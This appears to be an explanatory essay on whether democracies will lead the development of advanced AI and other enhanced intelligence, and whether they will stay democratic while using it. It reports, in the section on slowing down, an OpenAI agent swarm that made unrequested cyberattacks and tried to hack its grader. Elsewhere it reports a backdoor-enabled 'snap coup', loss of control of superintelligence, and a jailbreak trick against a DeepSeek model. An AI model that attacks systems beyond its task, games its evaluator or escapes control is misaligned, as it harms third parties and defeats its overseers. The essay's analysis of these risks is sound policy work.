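# Will Democracies Lead the Development of Enhanced Intelligence, and Will They Stay Democratic in Using It?

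## The argument and the claims it depends on

Enhanced-intelligence technologies produce intelligence beyond the ordinary human level, either in machines or by altering or assisting human brains. Since at least the 1980s, some engineers, executives and politicians have argued that technologically advanced democracies will develop these technologies first, and that democratic principles will therefore govern their use. "Democratic principles" here means contested elections, legal limits on rulers, civil liberties, and public accountability for the use of force and surveillance.

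A version of the argument now guides policy. Axios reported in *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) that President Donald Trump had declared that the United States started the artificial intelligence (AI) race and was going to win it. McDonald writes in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that successive American presidents and Silicon Valley executives have repeatedly said democracies must outpace China at the frontier of AI or face strategic defeat.

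The argument joins two claims. The leadership claim is that advanced democracies will be first to develop these technologies and will stay ahead. The preservation claim is that a democracy which leads will keep democratic principles while using them. The preservation claim does not follow from the leadership claim, and the gap is easier to see with the premises written out:

1. Advanced democracies will develop enhanced intelligence before other states do.
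2. The first developer, or a coalition of allied developers, will shape how the rest of the world uses it.
3. The developer will keep control of what it builds.
4. The developer will remain democratic while it holds and uses the technology.

### The technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems, or models, on huge quantities of data using compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most leading American companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. RAND Europe (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Superintelligence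 is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. On the human side, brain-computer interfaces are devices that link brain activity to a computer, and genetic selection means choosing among embryos by their DNA, here in the hope of having more intelligent children.

Most of the debate concerns AI, mainly because of speed. A child born from a selected embryo takes about twenty years to grow up, and researchers have built brain-computer interfaces mostly to restore lost speech and movement. A developer can copy an AI system as many times as its compute allows and set the copies to work on building a better one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why many experts think this ability could be decisive. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, the supply of human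 experts no longer limits progress. Whoever reaches that point with a small lead could then widen it too quickly for any rival to catch up.

### How the premises can come apart

The first state to develop enhanced intelligence can set terms for everyone else only if its lead is large or lasting. Proponents of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expect it to be both. They think the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. That advantage would come from weapons such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Some hope for a gentler route, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses its position to press other states into a non-proliferation agreement.

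Critics doubt that any lead would last so long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the durable lead as an unproven assumption, because Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with far less compute. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly objects to the idea that the winner takes all, because good models quickly become cheap and plentiful. This is fair evidence about AI so far, but weaker evidence about a period of recursive self-improvement, when the dominance doctrine predicts that rivals will stop catching up as they usually have.

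Amadori and colleagues find that nearly all experts who expect superintelligence soon agree that people could not control such a system if its builders had failed to make it act on their goals. These experts disagree about whether researchers will solve that problem in time. Those who expect failure hold the extinction doctrine, the view that humanity will die out or permanently lose power. A democracy could build superintelligence first and still lose control of it, because a country's constitution does not solve the engineering problem.

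A democracy could lead the development of superintelligence, shape its use, and keep it under human control, and still stop being a democracy. Suppose the country's laboratories build it first, no rival catches up, other states accept the country's terms, and the system does exactly what its operators tell it to do. The operators are a company's leadership and a few officials. A court orders them to stop using the system against their political opponents, but they ignore the order, and nobody has the means to enforce it.

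Amadori and colleagues call this a "snap coup" and point out that a single engineer might manage one by hiding a backdoor in the system. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in charge. Democracy could also fail slowly. In *Tearing at the Seams* (2026), Von Knebel reviews research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote and finds that much of the explanation is that states needed willing soldiers and taxpayers, and employers needed educated workers. If machines can fight and work, citizens lose the bargaining power this gave them, even if nobody stages a coup.

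An advocate who stresses how decisive superintelligence will be makes the preservation claim harder to defend. The more power it gives a state over its rivals, the more it gives whoever runs the system over that state's own legislature, courts and voters. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to be less powerful, automating much human work but giving no state the means to overcome all the others. If they are right, domestic institutions have a better chance of surviving, but being first gives a state less advantage abroad.

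### What it means to lead

The simplest meaning of "lead" is to invent something first. The word usually has this meaning in discussions of a race to AGI, though *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) notes that some analysts doubt whether anyone will recognize AGI when they reach it.

Having the best system is different, because which system is best can change. The Asia Society essay cites usage data from Cursor, a programming tool, showing that the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025.

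A country can also lead by making the inputs. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) identifies China's lack of access to these machines as a major obstacle to its chip production. The Netherlands can therefore matter a great deal to the race without training a frontier model. Governments can also intervene most directly in inputs, through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or remote computing to named countries.

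Finally, a country can lead by deploying AI most widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the US Senate, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), that analysts overrate China when they measure its capacity to innovate and neglect its capacity to spread innovations through the economy. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argued that the United States was preparing for a short race to AGI when it should prepare for the long process of spreading AI through its economy. Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will reduce the benefits, so a country that loses the race to AGI but handles such damage well might gain more over time. Deployment abroad also matters. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) documents a substantial presence of Chinese open models in American research,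 and infers that leadership depends partly on whose models and tools other people build upon.

Which country leads in a given year can depend on which of these measures is used. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, counts 79 frontier models released by Chinese organizations in 2025 and 68 by American ones, but Chan judges the best American models to be several months or more ahead. Kahl and Mitre warn in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest over military use, economic adoption and the world's AI infrastructure.

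The kind of leadership that matters to the argument is the kind that gives the leader power to shape how others use the technology. If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage within months, that means leading in invention. If the benefits arrive over decades, it is closer to leading in deployment. In either case, evidence that an American company has the best model this month does not establish that democracies will lead.

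### What it means to be democratic

People usually call a state democratic because of how it governs at home. V-Dem, a political science project at the University of Gothenburg, tries to measure this by asking experts, typically five, to rate each country for each year. It uses experts because laws alone can mislead. A legislature may have the right to investigate the government, but judging whether it really does so takes knowledge of the country. Some experts are stricter or more reliable than others, so a statistical model compares their ratings of the same countries and of invented test cases. It then adjusts for these differences and produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

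V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections and the freedoms around them with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, also sort countries into four types:

- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or freedom of expression and association falls short.
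- An electoral democracy meets those standards.
- A liberal democracy adds effective courts and legislatures, protected civil liberties and equality before the law.

Countries close to a boundary fall into a "grey zone", so the report gives a best estimate of 87 democracies in the world, with a range from 74 to 95.

The four types help in assessing the preservation claim because they allow for partial failure. A country can drop from liberal to electoral democracy if legal limits on its rulers weaken, even while it still holds real elections. Nord and colleagues judge that this happened in the United States in 2025.

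Freedom House (2026), an American organization, uses a simpler method. Its analysts give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 100, and the results determine whether it is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The analysts score conditions within a country's borders, so a government could spy on foreigners abroad or attack them with autonomous weapons without directly lowering its score.

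That omission matters because "democratic" might also describe how a state treats foreigners. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that the United States may come to control the most powerful AI systems almost alone. Other countries would then depend on American decisions for something essential to their security, though their citizens can't vote in American elections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a victorious liberal democracy might mostly leave other states alone, or might spread and entrench its own system among them. Many people would call only one of those outcomes democratic, but they would disagree about which.

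Control of AI companies also matters. Private firms build most frontier AI, and a country could hold fair elections while a handful of executives decided who may use the strongest systems and for what. Danielle Allen and E. Glen Weyl, in an essay that introduces part of the Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, warn that democratic control over key state functions could collapse and that political and economic power could concentrate in few hands. The indices give this little weight. Freedom House asks whether outside forces, including economic oligarchies, dominate people's political choices, but that question carries at most 4 of the 100 points.

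### An example with invented numbers

Someone can find every premise plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Take some numbers invented purely for illustration. A forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a democracy leads. If one does lead, the forecaster gives it a 75 percent chance of keeping control of the technology. If it leads and keeps control, the forecaster gives it a 70 percent chance of staying democratic. The chance that all three things happen is

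0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.42,

or 42 percent, which is worse than a coin toss. The other 58 percent divides into a 20 percent chance that no democracy leads, a 20 percent chance that one leads and loses control, and an 18 percent chance that one leads, keeps control and stops being democratic.

The calculation assumes that the leader shapes how others use the technology. If the chance of that were 80 percent, the total would fall to about 34 percent. Each estimate is also conditional on the ones before it, so the 70 percent is the chance that a democracy survives while a few of its people hold an exceptionally powerful technology. A good record in ordinary times may be a poor guide to that chance.

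| Invented case | Leads | Keeps control | Stays democratic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 80% | 75% | 70% | 42.0% |
| Better odds of leading | 90% | 75% | 70% | 47.3% |
| Better odds of control | 80% | 85% | 70% | 47.6% |
| Better odds of staying democratic | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48.0% |
| Pessimist about democracy | 80% | 75% | 30% | 18.0% |
| Optimist about democracy | 80% | 75% | 90% | 54.0% |
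| Faster race, weaker control | 90% | 65% | 70% | 41.0% |

Adding ten points to the lowest estimate, here the one for staying democratic, raises the total most because those points are then multiplied by the two larger numbers. But the differences are small. The total depends far more on how widely reasonable people disagree about an estimate. If they put the chance of leading anywhere between 70 and 90 percent, the total ranges only from about 37 to 47 percent. If they put the chance of staying democratic anywhere between 30 and 90 percent, the total ranges from 18 to 54 percent. The estimate for control can matter just as much, since a forecaster who put it at only 10 percent would get a total below 6 percent.

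The last row of the table shows a policy that raises the odds of leading by ten points and lowers the odds of control by the same amount. The total falls slightly, so a country could improve its position in the race while making the outcome it wants less likely. Democracies might also survive in a world where no state gains a commanding lead, so these totals don't measure the overall chance of a good outcome.

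### Four positions

Supporters of democratic leadership include Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler. Many favor an "entente" strategy, in which allied democracies gain and keep a lead and bring other states into their coalition on the democracies' terms. As Amadori and colleagues observe, advocates of this strategy seldom predict confidently that it will succeed. They present it as something democracies must attempt.

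Other analysts think autocracies could take the lead. Kahl and Mitre, for instance, believe China's state-directed fusion of civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial AI into military power. Katzke, Futerman and von Knebel doubt the preservation claim, and fear that a leading democracy could stop being democratic because of the technology that put it ahead.

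*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues against racing to superintelligence. It holds that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race, and that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as though it were in one. On this view, American talk of a race is itself dangerous because it may persuade China to start racing.

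## The case for democratic leadership

K. Eric Drexler gave an early version of the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about nanotechnology. He expected engineers to build assemblers, machines that can put together almost anything atom by atom, and replicators, machines that copy themselves. He also expected AI systems that could do engineering, including building better AI systems.

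Drexler thought the first state to make these breakthroughs would gain a great deal. Replicators could become abundant within days because each copy makes more copies. If engineers designed weapons in advance, the state could start producing them as soon as it had a working assembler, and build a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. The same technology would also help a state govern. With software that understands speech, police could listen to everyone without employing half the population as listeners, whereas even the most ruthless police have no use for a nuclear bomb.

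Drexler then asked what would happen to people once a state no longer needed their work. Totalitarian states killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even though they depended on human labor and mass killing was hard to organize. If machines did the work, such a state might eliminate people wholesale. A democracy that no longer needed its people as taxpayers or bureaucrats might leave them freer. Drexler concluded that it would be too dangerous to let an oppressive state take the lead.

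Drexler also thought democracies could prevent it. They had led in most of science and technology for decades, and he saw no reason why, together, they couldn't stay ahead and use the time to build defenses. To keep AI systems reliable, he suggested a method computer scientists already used, in which several programmers independently write programs to solve the same problem and the programs vote on the answer, so that a mistake in one design does little harm.

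Drexler said less about whether a democracy would stay democratic. His hopeful case assumes that a government remains under democratic control after it no longer needs its citizens. Von Knebel's review of why rulers gave ordinary people the vote is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### How intelligence becomes power

The modern version of the argument mostly leaves out nanotechnology. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines a national security adviser who has to respond when such a country appears, able to think through ten steps for every one the adviser's government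 can.

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested how 100 million such geniuses might divide their work. Ten million might plan military strategy, ten million manufacture drones and ten million research new weapons, while others work on intelligence analysis and general science. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

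In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a large technological lead destroyed much of Iraq's army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. He argued that a lead of only a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time.

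These are analogies, but the best evidence that AI already brings power comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the Firefox browser's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

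A lead in AI may turn into military power quickly in some fields and slowly in others. A cyberattack needs little beyond software and computers, but a drone fleet needs much more. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers.

### Why a lead might grow

Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in everything else. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Once AI systems do much of the research, extra compute also provides extra researchers. Parrack (2026) makes a similar case in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, based on an estimate that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

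Whether the lead grows depends on how much faster the leader moves than the follower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower is six months behind and both sides advance at the same steady pace, so the gap stays at six months. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower does not, the leader makes two years of progress in one, and the follower ends that year 18 months behind. But if both sides double their pace, the follower needs only three months to reach the leader's current position. AI that speeds up research for everyone can therefore shorten a lead.

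There is already evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without human intervention, but could soon.

The lead can grow only if democracies keep some of the acceleration to themselves. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools that make them is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic believes Chinese developers have stayed close partly by smuggling chips and renting compute abroad. It also accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better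 one. If the United States and its allies blocked these practices, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

This is the most practical part of the case because it sets out what governments should do. It also rests on a judgment that Chinese researchers, whom Anthropic itself calls world-class, won't find another way to catch up.

### Why autocracy might become permanent

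Rulers have always needed people willing to carry out repression by reading letters, following suspects and firing on crowds. Anthropic argues that this dependence has limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers alone couldn't manage.

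In the June essay, Amodei describes how much further a government might go. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but an army of automated drones might obey them all. A surveillance system could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from data that is already widely available.

If such a regime could last forever, falling behind it could be irreversible. Democracies lost ground to dictatorships in the 1930s and later recovered it, but a government that could detect every conspiracy and do without soldiers who might disobey might leave nobody able to do the same. Even a modest chance of permanent repression would be a strong reason to keep autocracies from getting far ahead. Amodei calls it only a possibility, and a dictator could presumably still fall to rivals inside the regime.

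Supporters also argue that a comfortable lead makes accidents less likely. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. These figures are good evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but they provide little evidence about which country's developers would keep control of a superintelligence.

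In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Altman described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to cement their own power, with no third option. He therefore wanted an American-led coalition, with stronger security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, and new international arrangements for setting rules. Critics of racing to develop AI think an agreement with China is a third option.

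### The coalition strategy

Amodei set out his version of the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Democracies would use their lead in AI to gain military superiority and deter rivals, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined them.

Amodei added details to the plan in June 2026. Members would trade chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and work together to deny both to adversaries. This is more realistic for AI than for most technologies, because the companies that make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each of those countries would have to cooperate, since a single large exporter could undo much of the others' work.

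Members would also defend one another by building cyberdefenses and drones, setting aside compute for classified work, and sharing intelligence gathered with AI's help. In peacetime they would spread the economic benefits. Amodei suggests, for example, that members could harmonize their drug approval systems so that patients get new AI-designed drugs sooner. Members would also help one another handle job losses and use compatible safety standards for AI models, so that companies wouldn't have to meet different rules in each country.

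Every government in the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against using AI to tyrannize its own people. The coalition would start with democracies that already share these aims and then admit less natural partners that were willing to meet its standards. Each new member would increase both the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join, with every country keeping authority over its own affairs. If some refused, the coalition would still be in a strong position to contain them.

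Unlike a simple race, the plan gives autocracies a reason to change. But it has a gap in enforcement, because Amodei names no body to decide whether a member has broken the conditions. The United States, which has most of the frontier companies, would be the member best able to ignore such a decision. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes don't stop at a coalition's borders. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

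### How democracies would keep their principles

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Under this rule, a democracy could use AI to find enemy submarines or stop a cyberattack, but not to watch its whole population.

The rule is harder to apply to technologies that can do both. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, for example to resist an invasion like Russia's of Ukraine. He would ban their use at home and put the systems that direct them under the oversight of courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk.

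Supporters of democratic leadership can point out that democracies already have legal limits on government power. The United States, for example, has constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches, and laws that limit the use of soldiers at home. An autocracy would have to create such limits before it could apply them to AI. Citizens of democracies can also complain and be heard. Amodei sees public worry about AI as democratic accountability working properly, and thinks this worry has made policymakers unusually willing to act.

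AI could also strengthen citizens against the state. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, have access to AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them. A person who can't afford a good lawyer might then be better off than they are today.

All of this supports the view that democracies can keep their principles if they pass the necessary laws in time. Amodei holds this view but worries that they may be too slow. He says existing legal protections are not fully adequate for powerful AI, and that someone, possibly a company, could seize power quickly or in secret.

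### Slowing down within the lead

For years, the case for democratic leadership in AI was also an argument against slowing its development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would keep developing AI even if democracies slowed down.

By September Amodei had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over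 much of the internet.

Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

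As Bauschard summarizes it, democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A six-month lead gives them at most six months to spend on safety before a Chinese project could pull ahead.

Under this rule, export controls are part of the case for caution, because a longer lead allows more time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but Anthropic's own paper in May put the American lead at only "at least several months". To get the time he wants, the democracies would need to widen their lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or persuade China to slow down too.

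Parrack thinks the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests, because its main advantage is compute, which matters more than a few months of research. As AI takes over more work, a country with nine times the compute can run more AI researchers, workers and soldiers, even if its best model is only slightly better. Parrack recognizes that this could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls collapsed during the slowdown.

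*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law and repeats that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Under the proposal, regulators could stop a company from training a model as well as from releasing it. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Amodei now prefers to hold back models that pass certain capability levels without matching safeguards, and no longer favors a cap on the compute companies use for research.

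Another proposal is a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build better ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times reports that Anthropic adopted 14. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A single wait causes little delay, but over four generations, waits of 14 days would add up to at most eight weeks, and waits of 90 days could add up to nearly a year. The true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. Even so, a company that followed Amodei's recommendation could lose a lead of several months fairly quickly if its rivals didn't wait.

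Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Altman has moved in a similar direction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, but they also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that they give governments no role in enforcing those limits.

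### The national-dominance version

The US government makes its own version of the argument in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" for the United States. The plan describes allies largely as countries that should adopt American chips, models and standards and apply American export controls.

Amodei criticizes the instinct to treat AI as trade policy and try to spread one's own technology around the world. In the coalition he proposes, other democracies would share the means of production, members would defend one another, and the United States would have to accept the same limits on repression as everyone else. A country can dominate without accepting any limits, so a strategy of national dominance depends much more on American institutions holding up by themselves.

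The two versions also differ on speed. When Amodei called for slowing down in September 2026, Trump responded to the debate with a series of social media posts about winning. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei approvingly quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning about the danger of a Chinese lead. He and the administration therefore share that fear, but Amodei would give up some of the American lead for safety.

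In practice, the versions aren't always easy to tell apart. The administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. Amodei welcomed the hotline. Anthropic praises the administration's efforts to export American AI, and it hopes for a future in which every company at the frontier is American and American AI is the backbone of the world economy. A citizen of France or Japan might reasonably ask how that future differs from dominance.

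### Who gains from the argument

Several of the best-known advocates stand to make money if governments accept their case. Amodei and Altman run companies that would benefit from controls on Chinese competitors, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Anthropic made a record-breaking stock market debut in November 2026, less than three months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

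Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to serve its mission, and that its example pushes competitors to behave better because talented people prefer to work for responsible companies. Anthropic has also refused to sell its models to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, as Chhabra told the Senate. The laws Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with them.

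Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has sometimes accepted a disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes has not. The 14-day wait fits that mixed record. It is a real restraint that the company imposed on itself, but it is much shorter than the wait its chief executive recommended.

A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Drexler reached much the same conclusion decades before any of these companies existed. But a financial interest is a good reason to doubt particular claims that outsiders can't easily check. For example, Anthropic bases its view that Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation partly on what it sees in its own customer accounts, and the policy it recommends in response would protect its own products.

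## The case that autocracies could take the lead

Nearly everyone who thinks an autocracy could lead in AI has China in mind. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, argues that frontier AI work takes talent, data, energy and compute on a scale that only the United States and China can manage. Some writers expect China to get ahead, while others expect it to stay so close behind that a democratic lead would be short or worth little.

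### Who has the authority to control AI

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage because nobody in them has enough power to control the technology. In the United States, warnings from eminent scientists have no effect, and legislators move too slowly. When AI companies call for regulation, people suspect them of trying to shut out competitors. The president calls the worries a hoax. Gardels thinks Americans can hope at most for the companies to slow down voluntarily, roughly as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait between models.

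China's Communist Party has the authority to act and a strong motive. It does not intend to let AI threaten its rule, so it will insist on systems that are loyal to it. Gardels cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists AI's threats to political and ideological security alongside cyberattacks, espionage and military conflict.

Gardels mainly uses "rule" to mean "govern", so the argument is mostly about whether a developer can keep control of what it builds, and less about who will build it first. China could govern AI firmly and still be the second country to develop superintelligence.

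Neither the Party's authority nor a democratic constitution solves the engineering problem of making a superintelligence obey. A model could avoid every forbidden political topic and still be dangerous. Gardels acknowledges that official Chinese propaganda dismisses warnings about loss of control as fear-mongering.

Even political loyalty may be hard to enforce. Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) points out that China's censors have relied on blocking websites and filtering searches, whereas a chatbot can undermine the official line in a private conversation. But the censors have had some success with chatbots too. Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) reports that tests of major Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang.

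Gardels's argument would be wrong if a democratic government ordered a powerful company not to train or release a dangerous model and enforced the order. A Chinese system escaping the Party's control would also be evidence against it.

### Science as a way to build the state

Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, gives a historical reason to expect that China's commitment to AI will last. In the late nineteenth century, when foreign powers were carving up China, the reformer Kang Youwei concluded that Europe was strong because of its industry, machines and navies, and he wanted the state to send students abroad to learn how to build them. Deng Xiaoping reached much the same conclusion after taking power in 1978, and made science and technology the driver of his reforms. American military power kept up the pressure, and the Gulf War of 1991 convinced Chinese officers that their forces were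 decades behind.

The Party also believes that society will slide into chaos unless the state watches and manages it. It put up cameras in the 1990s, built the Great Firewall to filter the internet, and later drew on the personal data that commercial platforms collect. AI could bring both economic growth and closer control, so the state has two reasons to keep funding it. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) likewise places China's AI policy in a tradition of state-led technology dating back to 1949.

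Bequelin rejects the idea of a race and does not predict that China will win. China has smaller capital markets than the United States, poorer consumers, much less compute and more difficulty attracting foreign talent. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that lasting development needs both a strong state and a society strong enough to check it. Bequelin thinks the Party has so far managed without such a society. But China has now reached the income level at which growth has stalled in many countries.

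A long stagnation would be good evidence that the Party's method had stopped working. Bequelin's account of the Party's motives would be wrong if the Party stopped directing AI, or held AI back even where it served growth and control.

### Money and electricity

The Chinese government can direct capital and energy toward AI in ways that no American government can. American Affairs describes a national AI fund that starts with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. Provinces that want a share usually have to add their own money. Local officials win promotion by showing results, so they compete to attract AI companies. Many cities offer vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute, and single vouchers in Hangzhou have been worth up to $1.1 million.

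Another national program sends computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap land and power. In Guizhou, a mountainous and historically poor province, the local power company built five substations and 130 transmission lines for one cluster of data centers. In the United States, a developer can wait up to a decade for permits and a grid connection.

The competition among officials also wastes money, because they crowd into whatever industry Beijing favors, as they did with solar panels and electric vehicles. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power.

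Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, either. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou's AI compute is about a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at a single site in Memphis. American companies, meanwhile, have raised enormous sums without central direction. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support their expansion. China's advantage would matter more if electricity became the main limit on AI, or if China could make enough advanced chips itself.

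### Deployment and data

The Chinese state can also push AI into use. Its August 2025 "AI+" plan targets 70 percent integration of AI into six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A manufacturing plan calls for a thousand industrial AI agents and five hundred demonstration projects. McDonald counts 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and reports that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's AI. China could lead in deployment even with slightly worse models.

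But these numbers measure installations better than benefits. A hospital that installs a chatbot to please its superiors counts the same as one that uses it to catch more cancers. Bequelin notes that officials' careers depend on measurable targets and that some officials manipulate the data. Ding's doubts about how well China spreads innovations are another reason for caution, though they date from two years before the AI+ plan.

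WIRED's *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* summarizes the usual version of an older argument, in which China outstrips the West because its companies and government can collect data without the limits that liberal democracies impose. Schneier and Waldo (2019), in *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*, call the belief that surveillance gives China an advantage misleading and dangerous. They point out that even nuclear weapons did not make the first country to develop them the dominant power for a century, although governments did all the research in secret.

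The kind of data also matters. Footage from street cameras helps companies build facial recognition systems, but it does little to teach a model mathematics or programming. China's advantage is more plausible in surveillance, where some research finds that repression creates demand for AI.

### Public opposition

Chinese people report much more positive views of AI than Americans do. Wang cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

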